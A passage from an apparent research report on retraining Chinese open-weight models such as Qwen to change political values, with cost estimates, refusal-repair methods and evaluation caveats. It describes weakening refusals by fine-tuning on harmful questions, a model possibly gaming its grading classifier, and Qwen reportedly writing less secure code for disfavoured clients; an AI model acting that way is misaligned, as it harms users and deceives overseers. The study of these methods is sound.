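| Qwen3.8-27B (Chinese) | 2.32 | 22% |

The training reduced propaganda from about 177 of 803 answers to about 7, close to the level of the Western models. The fact score rose from 2.32 to 2.98, closing 40 per cent of the gap to Inkling's score. But the fact score depends on more than political slant. GLM 5.3 stated slightly more of the facts than Arete even though it produced propaganda in 15 per cent of its answers, while Google's Gemma produced almost no propaganda but stated fewer facts.

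The two improvements may largely reflect the same change in the answers. If every answer that lost its propaganda had previously scored 0 for denying a fact and now scored Arete's average, that would raise the overall fact score by 0.21 × 2.98 = 0.63 points, nearly all of the 0.66-point gain. The real contribution must be smaller if some of those answers had stated facts while endorsing the state's conduct. Refusals complicate the comparison because a flat refusal lowers the fact score but doesn't count as propaganda, since it contains no phrase for Grok to quote.

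Nous trained Arete on answers from a teacher model. Nous first planned to use Nemotron 3 Ultra as the teacher, a 550-billion-parameter model described in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Китайская ИИ-модель Qwen начала ориентироваться на западные ценности после апгрейда* that Nous rejected Nemotron because it had absorbed too many Chinese values, and chose Inkling, an open-weight model from Thinking Machines, instead. Nous suspects that NVIDIA trained Nemotron with the help of Chinese models.

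The suspicion is reasonable, since The Decoder's *Nvidia reveals what really goes into a modern multimodal model* reports that Nvidia trained a smaller model in the same family on outputs from Qwen, Kimi and a DeepSeek model. But CTGT's experiment suggests that such training doesn't always pass on a slant, and in Nous's own table Nemotron produced propaganda in only 0.6 per cent of its answers. Whatever put Nous off must have appeared mainly on other prompts. Inkling's much higher fact score would have been reason enough to prefer it.

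The training data came to about 52.8 million tokens, roughly an 850th of the 45 billion used in Olmo 3's post-training, and Nous trained on it twice. Nous concludes that the Chinese slant is a thin layer added late in training. Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba's AI to say things China usually censors* quotes the company's broader claim: "The values in any open model are only ever one fine-tune away." A test of one model on one country's politics is not enough to support a claim about all open models, and Nous acknowledges that it didn't remove every behaviour tied to Qwen's original viewpoint.

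Nous also argues that the leading AI developers share too similar a worldview, and that open weights guard against this. Arete itself adds little variety, since on this test it now resembles the Western models more than it did before.

### Snowdon and the Public AI Constitution

The developers of Snowdon 1.1 Small used the Public AI Constitution as the target for the model's values, so outsiders can read the target and object to it. Luca Patriniche, Bradley Bell and 12 co-authors published the document in August 2026 and based it on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It requires a model to be safe, ethical, impartial, helpful and compliant with the relevant guidelines, with safety and ethics taking precedence.

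The model card, *Snowdon 1.1*, cites a 2026 technical report from Imperial College London, *Cheap and Effective Re-Alignment of Frontier Models through Capability-Preserving Model Steering*. The starting model was the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The aim was for it to engage with political questions in the same way whichever country they concern, and to present contested subjects in a balanced way.

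The constitution is meant to apply everywhere, but the training concentrated on China. Subject experts listed 866 topics in Chinese politics, society and international relations, which the team expanded into 3,934 sensitive prompts. The team then made a small edit to the weights, intended to reduce evasive and one-sided answers on these topics while disturbing the model's other predictions as little as possible. Next, the team ran one round of direct preference optimisation on pairs of answers. The preferred answer in each pair complied with the constitution, and the other came from an early edited version of the model. Human experts and three other open models helped prepare the pairs.

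On PerspectiveBench, a set of 80 prompts, the original Qwen scored near the bottom for critical analysis and for including different perspectives, and near the high end of three measures of one-sidedness. Snowdon improved on both counts. These scores also reflect slant, which a refusal rate does not measure.

The team also derived 1,219 specific policies from the constitution and wrote 100 deliberately difficult prompts for each, or 121,900 in all. This test is stricter than PerspectiveBench because a balanced answer can still fail if it leaves out a required qualification, such as which jurisdiction a statement applies to.

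A change like this can easily weaken the model's refusals of unsafe requests, because a method that suppresses political refusals may suppress those too. The original model refused 98.5 per cent of unsafe requests and Snowdon refused 97.8 per cent. A cruder version of the edit, adjusted to change the political answers by the same amount, reduced refusals to 73.2 per cent.

The model's abilities changed little. Scores in three of five categories stayed within 0.6 points of the original model's, and the only change larger than the variation between repeated runs was a gain of 2.07 points in knowledge and code. The card also describes the edit as two to five times "cheaper" than the cruder one, meaning that the model's predictions drift less from the original's, as measured by KL divergence.

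### Hirundo and Interpretic AI

Hirundo's first altered model, announced in January 2025, dealt with a different sort of bias. It was a version of a small DeepSeek model with up to 76 per cent less bias, according to Hirundo (2025). *DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B Debiased* presents this as a matter of fairness in customer-facing industries and doesn't mention censorship.

The best-known figures for Hirundo's "Westernized" Qwen come from the company's chief executive, Ben Luria. He told CBS News that the original model gave answers containing censorship, propaganda or political bias to 89.8 per cent of sensitive political prompts, and the altered model to 2.8 per cent. The test had 500 prompts on 15 topics. Luria described the target as "Western standards" for use in Western companies. Hirundo edits the weights, and argues that instructing a model to be unbiased works less well because the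 model often doesn't follow the instruction. CBS News cites a white paper that Hirundo shared with it, but doesn't name the version of Qwen or say who graded the answers.

Hirundo has published results for another model, Qwen3-Coder, which had a lower starting figure. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (anoni.net, 2026) reports that the share of answers with censorship, bias or propaganda fell from 46.6 to 4.0 per cent on a 500-question test that Hirundo wrote. This makes a large fall on Luria's test more plausible, but it doesn't confirm the 89.8 per cent.

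The Qwen3-Coder study also tested whether the security of the model's code depended on who the client was. The consultancy Booz Allen had reported that Qwen's code contained 130 per cent more security vulnerabilities when the model was told the work was for the US government. Hirundo asked Qwen3-Coder to write the same web service repeatedly, changing only the sentence that named the client, and then ran standard attacks on the results.

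Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries*, compares the security of apps that a model wrote for different clients before and after it was altered. Before the change, 70 per cent of the apps for a US defence contractor were open to attack, compared with 59 per cent for a Chinese one. Nearly half of the apps for a Hong Kong pro-democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone's private data, compared with about a third for a neutral client. Luria reports that the altered model no longer had these gaps, nor a third one that had appeared when the prompt asked for secure code.

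An attack on an app either works or fails, so this result depends less on a grader's opinion than the political scores do. But Hirundo picked the task because it showed the clearest gap in a small trial of 11. In another comparison, the altered model still wrote significantly less secure code for the US contractor than for a neutral client.

Interpretic AI, another company, released its own altered version of Qwen3.8-27B on 31 October 2026. The company tested the original and altered models in Chinese, using political questions that two academics had published in the journal *PNAS Nexus*. On the 113 sensitive questions, a language model classified 98 of the original's answers as censored (86.7 per cent) and 4 of the altered model's (3.5 per cent). Using a test written by others is a strength, but Interpretic didn't name the grading model or publish a paper or code. As of 1 November, anoni.net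 had found no independent replication of Interpretic's results or of Hirundo's on Qwen3-Coder.

### ReAligned-Qwen3.5

Eric Hartford of the American company Lazarus AI made ReAligned-Qwen3.5, a family of small models. The model card, *ReAligned-Qwen3.5-2B*, calls the models' target "International Institutional Consensus", meaning answers based on historical evidence, international reporting, human rights documentation, academic consensus and open discussion. Lazarus AI chose which institutions count, although the name suggests an existing agreement. The card acknowledges that every such choice involves values, and that the model may overcorrect towards Western institutions' views.

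Hartford asked the original Qwen3.5 a wide range of sensitive questions and kept only those it answered badly. He then trained adapters in two stages. The first taught the model to imitate factual, direct answers. The second used reinforcement learning to reward answers that a classifier, a separate small model trained on about 1.5 million examples, rated as free of Chinese state framing. This stage also rewarded coherent writing and the refusal of genuinely harmful requests.

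On a benchmark of ideological bias, the overall rate fell from 84.2 to 4.1 per cent, and the rate for the most strictly censored topics fell from 98.1 to 5.2 per cent. The card lists rates of 2.4 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.1 per cent for ChatGPT-4o, both American models from 2024. It doesn't identify the grader. If the classifier did the grading, the model was tested with the same classifier used to train it. Lazarus AI recommends additional human evaluation in case the model has learned to produce whatever the classifier scores well.

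### The results side by side

| Release | Starting model | Target values | Test | Before and after | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arete-27B | Qwen3.8-27B | "Western values", defined by Nous | 803 prompts by Nous | 22% → 0.9% | Grok 4.7 |
| Snowdon 1.1 Small | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Public AI Constitution | 80 prompts, then 121,900 | One-sided → more balanced | Judge with a written rubric |
| Hirundo's Qwen | Version not named | "Western standards", defined by Hirundo | 500 prompts | 89.8% → 2.8% | Not named |
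| Hirundo's Qwen3-Coder | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct | As above | 500 questions by Hirundo | 46.6% → 4.0% | Not named |
| Interpretic AI's Qwen | Qwen3.8-27B | No censorship | 113 questions by academics, in Chinese | 86.7% → 3.5% | Unnamed language model |
| ReAligned-Qwen3.5 | Qwen3.5 | "International Institutional Consensus", defined by Lazarus AI | Benchmark of ideological bias | 84.2% → 4.1% | Not named |

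Nous and Interpretic both started from Qwen3.8-27B, yet Nous found propaganda in 22 per cent of its answers and Interpretic found censorship in 86.7 per cent. Interpretic used only politically sensitive questions, while Nous also covered subjects such as education and the environment. Language probably matters too, since models in the *PNAS Nexus* study refused more often in Chinese than in English. A fall from 86.7 per cent is therefore not evidence of a bigger change than a fall from 22 per cent.

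Outside testing supports the claim that the original models are often slanted. In a study of 967 sensitive topics by the German company Aleph Alpha, models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers 17 to 41 per cent of the time, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026).

But the slant varies from one Chinese model to another. Ozerov's *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (2026) asked models from several countries hundreds of questions and found that some Chinese ones criticised their government. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash began its answer with "Yes". A buyer might get some of what these adaptations offer by choosing a different Chinese model.

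### Other value systems

All six releases in the table move a Chinese model towards Western or international positions. The training methods don't require that direction, and Lazarus AI says its method could in principle steer a model towards other ideologies.

There is little evidence from governments outside the West. iXBT mentions a Saudi chatbot built on the ALLaM model and adapted for Muslim users. It also mentions a version of ChatGPT that the United Arab Emirates reportedly uses, with added restrictions on what it will answer. iXBT gives no test results for either. ChatGPT is not an open-weight model, so the Emirates' version depends on OpenAI's cooperation.

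*Qwen3.5 9B Base Humane Interiority* is a small release on Hugging Face. Its developer trained it to favour benevolence and universalism over achievement and power, using categories from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's research on human values. The training used only 100 pairs of answers to invented dilemmas. The model's description reports no test, so it is unclear whether the training worked.

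### Reuse on other models

Lazarus AI says its training process works with any Chinese model, and was already applying it to Qwen3.6, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. It can reuse the classifier and the list of topics, but each new model still needs its own training run and a new selection of questions, because Hartford trains only on questions that model answers badly. Under the definition used here, this is repeated retraining rather than portable fine-tuning.

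On 29 November 2026, Hirundo released altered versions of 17 decision models from Perplexity, Cloudflare and others. Leybovich describes applying a "Westernization adapter", a small update to the Qwen part of each model. Across 496 matched pairs of requests, the adapter reduced the extra restriction on China by 46 to 82 per cent, depending on the model. On a public set of 110,520 requests, no model lost more than one percentage point of accuracy.

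Leybovich's description leaves unclear whether Hirundo trained the adapter once on a Qwen model and then added it to others built on the same weights, or trained a separate adapter for each of the 17. Only the first would be portable fine-tuning, applied here to products already in use.

Nous may soon have a reason to try a transfer. Hugging Face announced the next generation of Qwen on 4 December, 28 days after Arete's release (merve and Yakefu, 2026, *Welcome Qwen 4*). Nous has published Arete's weights, training data and test, so anyone can repeat the training on a Qwen 4 model, or could try copying Arete's diff vector to one if the architecture hasn't changed.

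## What does changing a model's values cost, and how much does portability save?

Changing the values of a mid-sized open-weight model probably costs tens of thousands of dollars the first time, mostly for labour. Changing the next model might cost a few thousand, because an organisation can reuse its training examples and tests. Copying the weight changes instead of retraining saves only the cost of the training run, which is probably between $150 and $1,600 for a model like Arete-27B.

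The cost of changing a model's values has five parts: writing down the values, making training examples, computing, evaluation, and serving (running the finished model for its users). The cost of computing is the easiest to estimate.

### The training run for Arete-27B

A standard estimate of the arithmetic in a training run is

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition as the text passes forward through the model. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight.

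Razzaq (2026), in *Nous Research Releases Arete-27B*, gives about 52.8 million training tokens. With 27 billion parameters, one pass over that many tokens takes

6 × 27 billion × 52.8 million ≈ 8.6 × 10¹⁸ operations

Nous went through its examples twice, and the figure of 52.8 million tokens probably counts one pass, which puts the total for both at 1.7 × 10¹⁹ operations. iXBT treats 52.8 million as the size of the dataset, and Cybernews quotes Nous on "fifty million tokens of carefully chosen supervision", which also sounds like a dataset. The step count doesn't settle the question. Razzaq reports 1,202 training steps of 48 examples each, or 57,696 examples in all. That is about twice the 29,236 answers in the training set, so the steps cover both passes, but the token figure could still cover one or both. Examples would average about 1,830 tokens if it covers one pass and 915 if it covers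 both, and either length is plausible. Counting the tokens in the published examples would settle it.

An H100, a common Nvidia GPU for training, can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the usual precision. A well-tuned run might reach 4 × 10¹⁴, so the two passes would take about 43,000 seconds, or 12 hours, on one GPU.

Twelve hours is a lower bound, and an ordinary run can take much longer. FriendliAI's *qwen3.6 27b lora 1000ex numina666 tulu334*, a model card on a hosting company's site, describes a small fine-tune of Qwen3.6-27B that took 39 minutes on one H100 to process 529,693 tokens. By the same formula, the GPU did about 3.7 × 10¹³ operations a second, less than a tenth of the assumed rate. At that speed, Arete's two passes would take 130 hours. The run processed one example at a time, which saves memory but is slow.

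The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* reports that the startup Arcee AI trained a model on 2,048 Nvidia B300 GPUs for 33 days at a cost of about $20 million, or roughly $12.30 per GPU-hour. Renting an H100 probably costs less, because the B300 is a newer, faster chip and the $20 million may include other expenses. Even at that price, 12 GPU-hours would cost about $150 and 130 would cost about $1,600.

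Neither figure includes failed or trial runs, and more ambitious training costs much more. Arcee AI's *Arcee-SuperNova* reports that in 2024 the company used 32 H100s for five days to distil a teacher model into a 70-billion-parameter Llama. That is 3,840 GPU-hours, or $47,000 at the same price.

Cybernews reports that Nous calls the cost "insignificant" compared with pretraining. If Qwen3.8-27B was pretrained on as much text as Qwen3, about 36 trillion tokens, Arete's two passes would add about one token for every 340,000 used in pretraining. This ratio is also relevant to legal thresholds for training compute.

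### What LoRA saves

Full fine-tuning needs a lot of memory as well as arithmetic. Nous trained all the language weights with AdamW, a standard optimiser that stores running averages for each weight. A typical set-up needs about 16 bytes per weight, so 27 billion weights take 432 gigabytes. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes, so the run would have needed at least six of them, even though one could do the arithmetic in about 12 hours.

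LoRA freezes the original weights. At two bytes each, they take up 54 gigabytes, which fits on a single H100. LoRA also doesn't compute updates to them, which lowers the 6 in the formula to about 4 and the training time from 12 hours to 8. Another model card hosted by FriendliAI describes a LoRA fine-tune of Qwen3.8-27B, the same starting model as Arete's, on about 21,500 examples. Its developer compressed the frozen weights to four bits each and used one rented H100. A single person can therefore afford a job of nearly Arete's size, though nobody seems to have tested whether a LoRA adapter would change the political answers as thoroughly as Nous's full fine-tune did.

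Managed fine-tuning services run the training for the customer and often charge by the token. At a hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens, Arete's two passes would cost $528. That is more than the lower estimate for renting the GPU, but it could easily be worth it to save a day of an engineer's time.

### Very large models

Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*. That is 104 times as many as Arete, but fine-tuning K3 takes less than 104 times the arithmetic because it is a mixture-of-experts model, in which only a small part of the parameters, called the active parameters, process any given token.

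Arcee's Trinity-Large-Thinking shows how small that part can be. It has about 400 billion parameters, but each token goes to only four of its 256 experts, The Decoder reports, so about 13 billion are active. If K3 had the same proportion, about 91 billion of its parameters would be active. (This is an assumption, not Moonshot's figure.) Training on Arete's examples would then take

6 × 91 billion × 105.6 million ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁹ operations

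or 40 GPU-hours at the faster rate, only 3.4 times as many as Arete.

Memory is a much bigger problem. The router may send the next token to any expert, so all 2.8 trillion weights have to be loaded. At 16 bytes per weight, full fine-tuning needs 44.8 terabytes, or 156 B300 GPUs with 288 gigabytes each. They could in theory finish the arithmetic in minutes, but loading the model and getting the software to work across all of them takes far longer, and the user pays for every GPU throughout. A one-day booking would cost about $46,000, of which the arithmetic accounts for about $500.

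Freezing the weights and compressing them to four bits each reduces this to 1.4 terabytes plus some working memory, which should fit on one server with eight B300s. That server would cost about $2,400 a day. LoRA therefore removes most of the computing cost for the largest models.

### Staff time and serving

Staff time is harder to price, but Chen, Wen and Kirchner paid experienced AI safety researchers $150 an hour in their study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Many newspapers and ministries would pay their own staff less.

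The cost of writing a value statement depends mostly on how many people have to agree. The Public AI Constitution, which the developers of Snowdon used, has 14 authors. If each had spent one 40-hour week on it at $150 an hour, it would have cost $84,000. At the same rate, one employee spending two weeks adapting an existing charter would cost $12,000.

To make the training examples, Nous collected Inkling's answers to 34,878 prompts and accepted about five in six. At 1,830 tokens each, all the answers come to 64 million tokens, or $320 at an invented price of $5 per million. Choosing topics, writing prompts and reading a sample of the answers could easily take another two weeks of work, or $12,000. Razzaq says Nous chose an open model as teacher to avoid terms of use that limit training on a model's outputs. An organisation that uses a closed model as teacher might not be legally allowed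 to use the resulting examples.

Building the test could cost more than either. Nous Research took at most 13 of its 803 prompts from any one source, so it needed at least 62 sources. At ten minutes per prompt, choosing and checking the required facts would take 134 hours and cost about $20,000. Running the test would cost much less. Nous had each model answer every prompt five times, and a language model could grade one model's 4,015 answers for perhaps $100. A person should still read a few hundred of them, which might take 20 hours and cost $3,000.

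A broader test multiplies the work. Ozerov, writing for the evaluation company Vals AI, asked questions in several languages, varied what the models knew about the user, and ran the models with and without an agent harness, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. Three hundred questions in four languages with three descriptions of the user make 3,600 answers before any repeats. Someone also has to be able to read all four languages.

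Serving an altered model costs the same as serving the original on the same hardware. But an organisation that used to pay a hosting company for each request may now have to keep its own copy running. Even at $1 an hour, a GPU rented around the clock costs $8,760 a year, over five times the higher estimate for training Arete. A compressed version of Arete takes up 17.2 gigabytes and fits on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The Atlantic Council describes laptops due in autumn 2026 that can run models of about 120 billion parameters. Compression changes the weights again, so the organisation should test the compressed version.

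### Prompts, constitutions and datasets

The most portable way to adapt a model's values is a system prompt, which is text that the operator places before every conversation. The operator can move it to any other model, whatever its architecture, by copying a file.

A system prompt works only if the model follows it, and Hirundo complains that Chinese models often ignore an instruction to be unbiased. Developers have to train models to follow the prompt. Supervised fine-tuning for Nous's Hermes 3, which takes its worldview from the system prompt, used nearly 400 million tokens, according to The Decoder. That is more than seven times the size of Arete's dataset, although Nous was also teaching Hermes many other things.

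A prompt also adds a little computation to every request. Processing 1,000 extra tokens on a 27-billion-parameter model takes 2 × 27 billion × 1,000 = 5.4 × 10¹³ operations, so after about 317,000 requests, processing the prompt has taken as many operations as Arete's training. Serving software can avoid most of this computation by processing an unchanging prompt once and reusing the stored result.

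A written constitution is equally easy to move, but it has no effect on a model until someone turns it into a prompt, examples or tests. The Snowdon team's 1,219 policies, for instance, could form the basis of tests for any model. A constitution is most useful when the examples go out of date, because the organisation can use it to write new ones to the same standard.

Each new model needs its own training run on a dataset, but the same dataset works across architectures and vocabularies because it is only text. Nous's published set has two answers to each prompt, one from Inkling and one from the original Qwen. Inkling's answers can train any model. Qwen's would be useful as the rejected answers in preference optimisation, but they will become outdated sooner, since the next Qwen may make different mistakes.

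The choice of examples can matter a lot even when the amount of training stays the same. FriendliAI's *qwen3.6 27b tulu 0 100 nothink assistant loss only* gives results for versions of Qwen3.6-27B trained with different shares of examples about giving difficult advice. On a test of harmful behaviour by AI agents, the untrained model misbehaved 65.5 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 38.7 per cent when a tenth of the examples were about difficult advice, 25.3 per cent at a fifth and 19.5 per cent at two fifths. Part of the first drop may have come from training in general, whatever the examples. The developer trained a version with no difficult-advice examples to check this, but had not yet tested it. The later drops are better evidence that the choice of examples matters, because those models all had the same amount of training.

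### Training recipes

A recipe, meaning the training method and the procedure for building its data, can also transfer to a new model. The best evidence is an August 2026 study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, who had AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 search for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and social bias.

For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a method and trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU. A separate program then scored the model on three to five safety tests. For each test, it calculated

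fraction closed = (score − score before training) / (perfect score − score before training)

and combined the fractions so that failing to improve on any one test brought the total down to zero. It disqualified methods that clearly damaged general knowledge, arithmetic or instruction-following. The agents were not allowed to train on outputs from Claude or any larger model.

The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The method for reducing deception, developed on Gemma-2-2B, still worked on a model 4.5 times the size. The team used the same method to train each larger model, rather than transferring weights from the smaller one.

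Reusing a training recipe saves the cost of searching for it. The training run itself costs about $6, but the search used five agents for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each, or $960 in total. If each agent also occupied a GPU the whole time, that adds about $3,000 at the price used above.

The agents' methods beat the best human proposals for all seven behaviours that people worked on, but Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

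None of the ten behaviours is a political or religious value profile. They all have public tests, which the search depends on. When the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement didn't generalise. A school network that wanted agents to find a training recipe for its charter would first have to build several good tests, so cheap automated research makes evaluation a larger share of the total cost.

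### How much weight transfer adds

Adding these estimates gives the combined cost for an organisation that adapts a 27-billion-parameter model and later moves to a new one. The calculation assumes staff cost $150 an hour, uses the higher figure for computing, and excludes serving, which costs the same in every case.

| Part of the bill (rough estimates) | First model | Next model, retrained | Next model, weights transferred |
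|---|---|---|---|
| Value statement | $12,000 | – | – |
| Training examples | $12,300 | – | – |
| Computing | $1,600 | $1,600 | Almost nothing |
| Building the test | $20,100 | – | – |
| Running and checking the test | $3,100 | $3,100 | $3,100 |
| Total | $49,100 | $4,700 | $3,100 |

Keeping the statement, examples and test cuts the bill by 90 per cent. Transferring the weights then saves $1,600, which is a third of the reduced bill but only 3 per cent of the original. If computing costs $150, the lower estimate, the transfer saves about 5 per cent of the reduced bill.

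So the objection that weight transfer saves the part that is already cheap is mostly right for models of this size. Transfer could even raise the total cost, because a copied fine-tune can fail without warning, and 11 extra hours of checking would use up the whole $1,600 saving.

The result depends on wages. At $30 an hour, checking the test would cost $600 instead of $3,000, and the higher computing estimate would make up 70 per cent of the second bill. An organisation with low wages, slow software and expensive GPUs would have more reason to try a transfer, although fixing the software might save it more.

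### Where transfer would still matter

Transfer is most valuable to someone who can't retrain because the examples are lost or private. Their alternative is to rebuild the dataset, if possible, at a cost of about $12,300. Of the methods that move a fine-tune without its examples, copying a diff vector between closely related models and correcting the logits have the best results.

Both the saving and the cost of testing grow in proportion to the number of value profiles. With fifty profiles, portability would save up to $80,000 in computing per release, but the checks would still cost $155,000. Personal profiles are different, because nobody reads through a separate test for each user. If a company kept an adapter for each of a million customers, retraining them at $1 each would cost $1 million for every new base model, and computing would be most of the total cost. PorTAL would help here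 too, because it reduces the number of examples needed.

A user can add a diff vector to a very large model one file at a time, without loading the whole model into 156 GPUs. For K3, this could avoid a $46,000 GPU booking. But the user would need a full fine-tune of an earlier model with the same architecture, and there is hardly any evidence that copying a diff vector works on large mixture-of-experts models. If an adapter is enough, retraining costs only about $2,400.

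Following 12 releases a year would cost up to $19,200 in retraining and $37,200 in testing, so frequent releases strengthen the case for portability only modestly. Because training takes hours and testing takes days, transferring the fine-tuning instead of retraining wouldn't get the model to users much sooner.

The upgrades users most want may also be the ones where they can't copy over their weight changes. The Decoder's *Qwen3.6-27B beats much larger predecessor on most coding benchmarks* reports that Alibaba's dense 27-billion-parameter model scored 77.2 on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, against 76.2 for the older Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. The older model is a mixture of experts with 397 billion parameters, so a diff vector made from it wouldn't fit the new one. But a user who had kept the training examples could use them to fine-tune the new model, with about a fifteenth of the memory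 the older one needs.

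## Do the new values hold beyond the questions used to test them?

Retrained models do well on new questions of the kind their developers trained them for. There is much less evidence that the change extends to other subjects or practical tasks, or that it survives further fine-tuning, and the results so far are mixed.

There is almost no direct evidence on whether transferred values hold beyond the test questions, because the transfer studies mostly measured skills and knowledge. The closest evidence comes from the few studies that transferred the refusal of harmful requests from one model to another.

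### Refusals as a test case

AlignBeam uses a helper model to restore refusals that harmless fine-tuning has weakened. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, proposed repairing the damage with a diff vector. They trained a copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat to answer 100 harmful questions helpfully. Subtracting the copy's weights from the original's gave a "safety vector", and they added half of it to each damaged model:

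δ_safe = θ_chat − θ_unsafe

θ_repaired = θ_damaged + 0.5 δ_safe

The difference between Meta's base model and the Chat version also includes everything the Chat version learned about being helpful, which is a reason not to subtract the base model.

The damaged models were versions the team had fine-tuned for programming, for mathematics and for following instructions in Chinese, English and Hindi. On three existing sets of harmful questions, with GPT-4 as the judge, average harmfulness fell from 18.6 to 5.1 per cent for versions trained with LoRA and from 9.2 to 1.5 per cent for fully fine-tuned ones. It also fell sharply on CatQA, a test the team wrote, but that result is weaker evidence because the 100 questions used to make the safety vector came from the same test.

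In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) store a similar repair in an adapter. They weaken the refusals in a copy of a model, then train a LoRA adapter that makes the copy imitate the original on harmful requests. They keep the adapter only in the layers that respond most strongly to harmful text compared with harmless text. For each new fine-tune of the model, they leave the adapter's weights fixed and use a few examples to set one number per layer, which controls how strongly the adapter applies there.

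The tests covered five models from the Qwen, GLM and Llama families, fine-tuned on four harmless tasks such as sorting news stories by topic. On average, the models gave harmful answers to 32.2 per cent of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 39.9 per cent after it and 28.4 per cent with the adapter. Accuracy on the tasks stayed at 90 per cent. Most of the reduction in harmful answers didn't depend on adjusting the adapter's strength. On one set of requests, Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell from 49.6 per cent to about 36 per cent with the adapter at its original strength, and to 34.6 per cent after the adjustment.

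Both studies only moved refusals between descendants of a single model, and SafeGene needed a new adapter for each of the five models. A newspaper that retrains its model for each new job could perhaps store its editorial line as an adapter and add it back each time, but the studies don't show that a political position would survive a move to the next release.

### How deep does the slant go?

Nous Research claims that the Chinese slant is a thin layer that modest retraining can remove. Arete-27B and Hirundo's Qwen both scored low for slanted answers, which fits that claim. But Hirundo's chief executive told CBS News that the unwanted parts of a model are hard to pinpoint because everything in it is entangled with much else.

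Colville, Yang and colleagues dispute the thin-layer view in *Guided Intelligence*, a report for the China Media Project. They distinguish censorship, which withholds information, from "guidance", which selects and frames the information readers get. When DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, most testers asked about censored topics such as Tiananmen, and developers soon released versions with the refusals removed. Colville and colleagues report that these versions still gave guided answers. They also tested models from ten companies, some of them built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of guidance. The guidance extended to religion, culture and China's reputation abroad, which a test built from a list of censored topics would miss.

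The study is qualitative, so it can show that guidance is present but not how common it is or how much retraining reduces it. It also doesn't directly contradict Nous. Removing a model's refusals doesn't change how it describes China, whereas Nous trained Arete on complete answers from another model. The finding counts against removing refusals, the cheapest kind of fix, but the thin-layer view could still be right about a more thorough one.

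Morgin.ai's 2026 measurements also suggest that a model may keep avoiding particular words even after someone removes its refusals. A word-level measure can detect this avoidance in an answer that looks cooperative, but not a slant conveyed through ordinary words and selective facts.

Another way to look for positive framing is to write the beginning of a model's reasoning for it. In *The Central Military Commission on AI in the Army*, an issue of a newsletter on Chinese AI, Colville asked Qwen3 about China's international reputation and began its reasoning with a statement that it had to remember what its fine-tuning had taught it about China. Qwen3 continued with a list of rules, including to keep the answer positive, focus on China's achievements and avoid criticism. When Colville replaced China with the United States, Kenya or Belgium, the rules were instead to give a neutral and objective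 answer.

This is weaker evidence than Colville suggests in calling it proof that Alibaba aligned its models to be positive about China. The planted sentence presupposes that such rules exist, so the model may have invented plausible ones. The difference between countries is harder to dismiss, though it comes from asking one model one question.

Further training would be a better test of how deep the new values go. If fine-tuning Arete on unrelated material brought back Qwen's old answers, the values Nous added would be the thin layer, with Alibaba's still underneath.

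### American moral answers from Chinese models

Questions about Chinese politics are also a narrow measure of a model's values. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models two questionnaires that researchers normally give to people, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2.0 and the World Values Survey. They compared the models' answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. All 20 models answered both questionnaires more like Americans than like Chinese people. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model to answer as a Chinese person, made only a slight difference.

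So a Chinese model can deny that there are labour camps in Xinjiang and still give fairly American answers to general moral questions. This makes it hard to speak of one set of Chinese values that a developer could replace with a Western set. Nous and Hirundo have mostly changed political positions, and the models' answers to wider moral questions may already have been mostly Western.

It also means their results are a poor guide for anyone with a different aim. A ministry in Indonesia that wanted a model to reflect Indonesians' moral views might have to move it away from answers that Chinese and American models share. None of the adaptations described earlier has shown that this is possible, and the weak effect of the Chinese persona suggests a prompt wouldn't be enough.

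Questionnaires are also a limited test of a model's values. A model may agree with a statement on a five-point scale but give advice that doesn't fit that answer when a user describes a real family quarrel.

### Tests, judges and teachers

The developer of an altered model usually chooses how to test it. For Arete, Nous chose the topics, the required facts, the judge and the teacher, Inkling. Inkling had the best fact score in Nous's comparison, so the test partly measures how much Arete came to resemble a model Nous had already picked. Someone with a different view of the state and the free market, for example, might choose different facts and get a different ranking.

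Results can depend heavily on the choice of judge. In the SafeGene tests, the main judge, a small model trained for moderation, classified about 43 per cent of the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B's answers as harmful. Wang and colleagues then gave a sample of 2,400 answers to a second judge, Qwen3.5-Flash, which classified 80 as harmful, or about 3 per cent. With the adapter, the second judge's count fell to 11. Both judges found fewer harmful answers with the adapter, but the rates they gave for the model without it differed more than tenfold. A figure such as "89.8 per cent of answers were slanted" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which judge produced it, even if the improvement is real.

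Min and colleagues, in *Propaganda AI*, propose an audit that doesn't require anyone to decide on the right answers first. It asks a model the same question in several wordings, groups the answers that mean the same thing and calculates their semantic entropy,

H = −Σ p_c log p_c

where p_c is the share of answers in group c. If every wording gets the same answer, H is 0. If the answers split evenly into two groups, H is 0.69. The audit flags a model when its entropy is low but its answers differ from those of other models, meaning that it is unusually sure of an unusual position.

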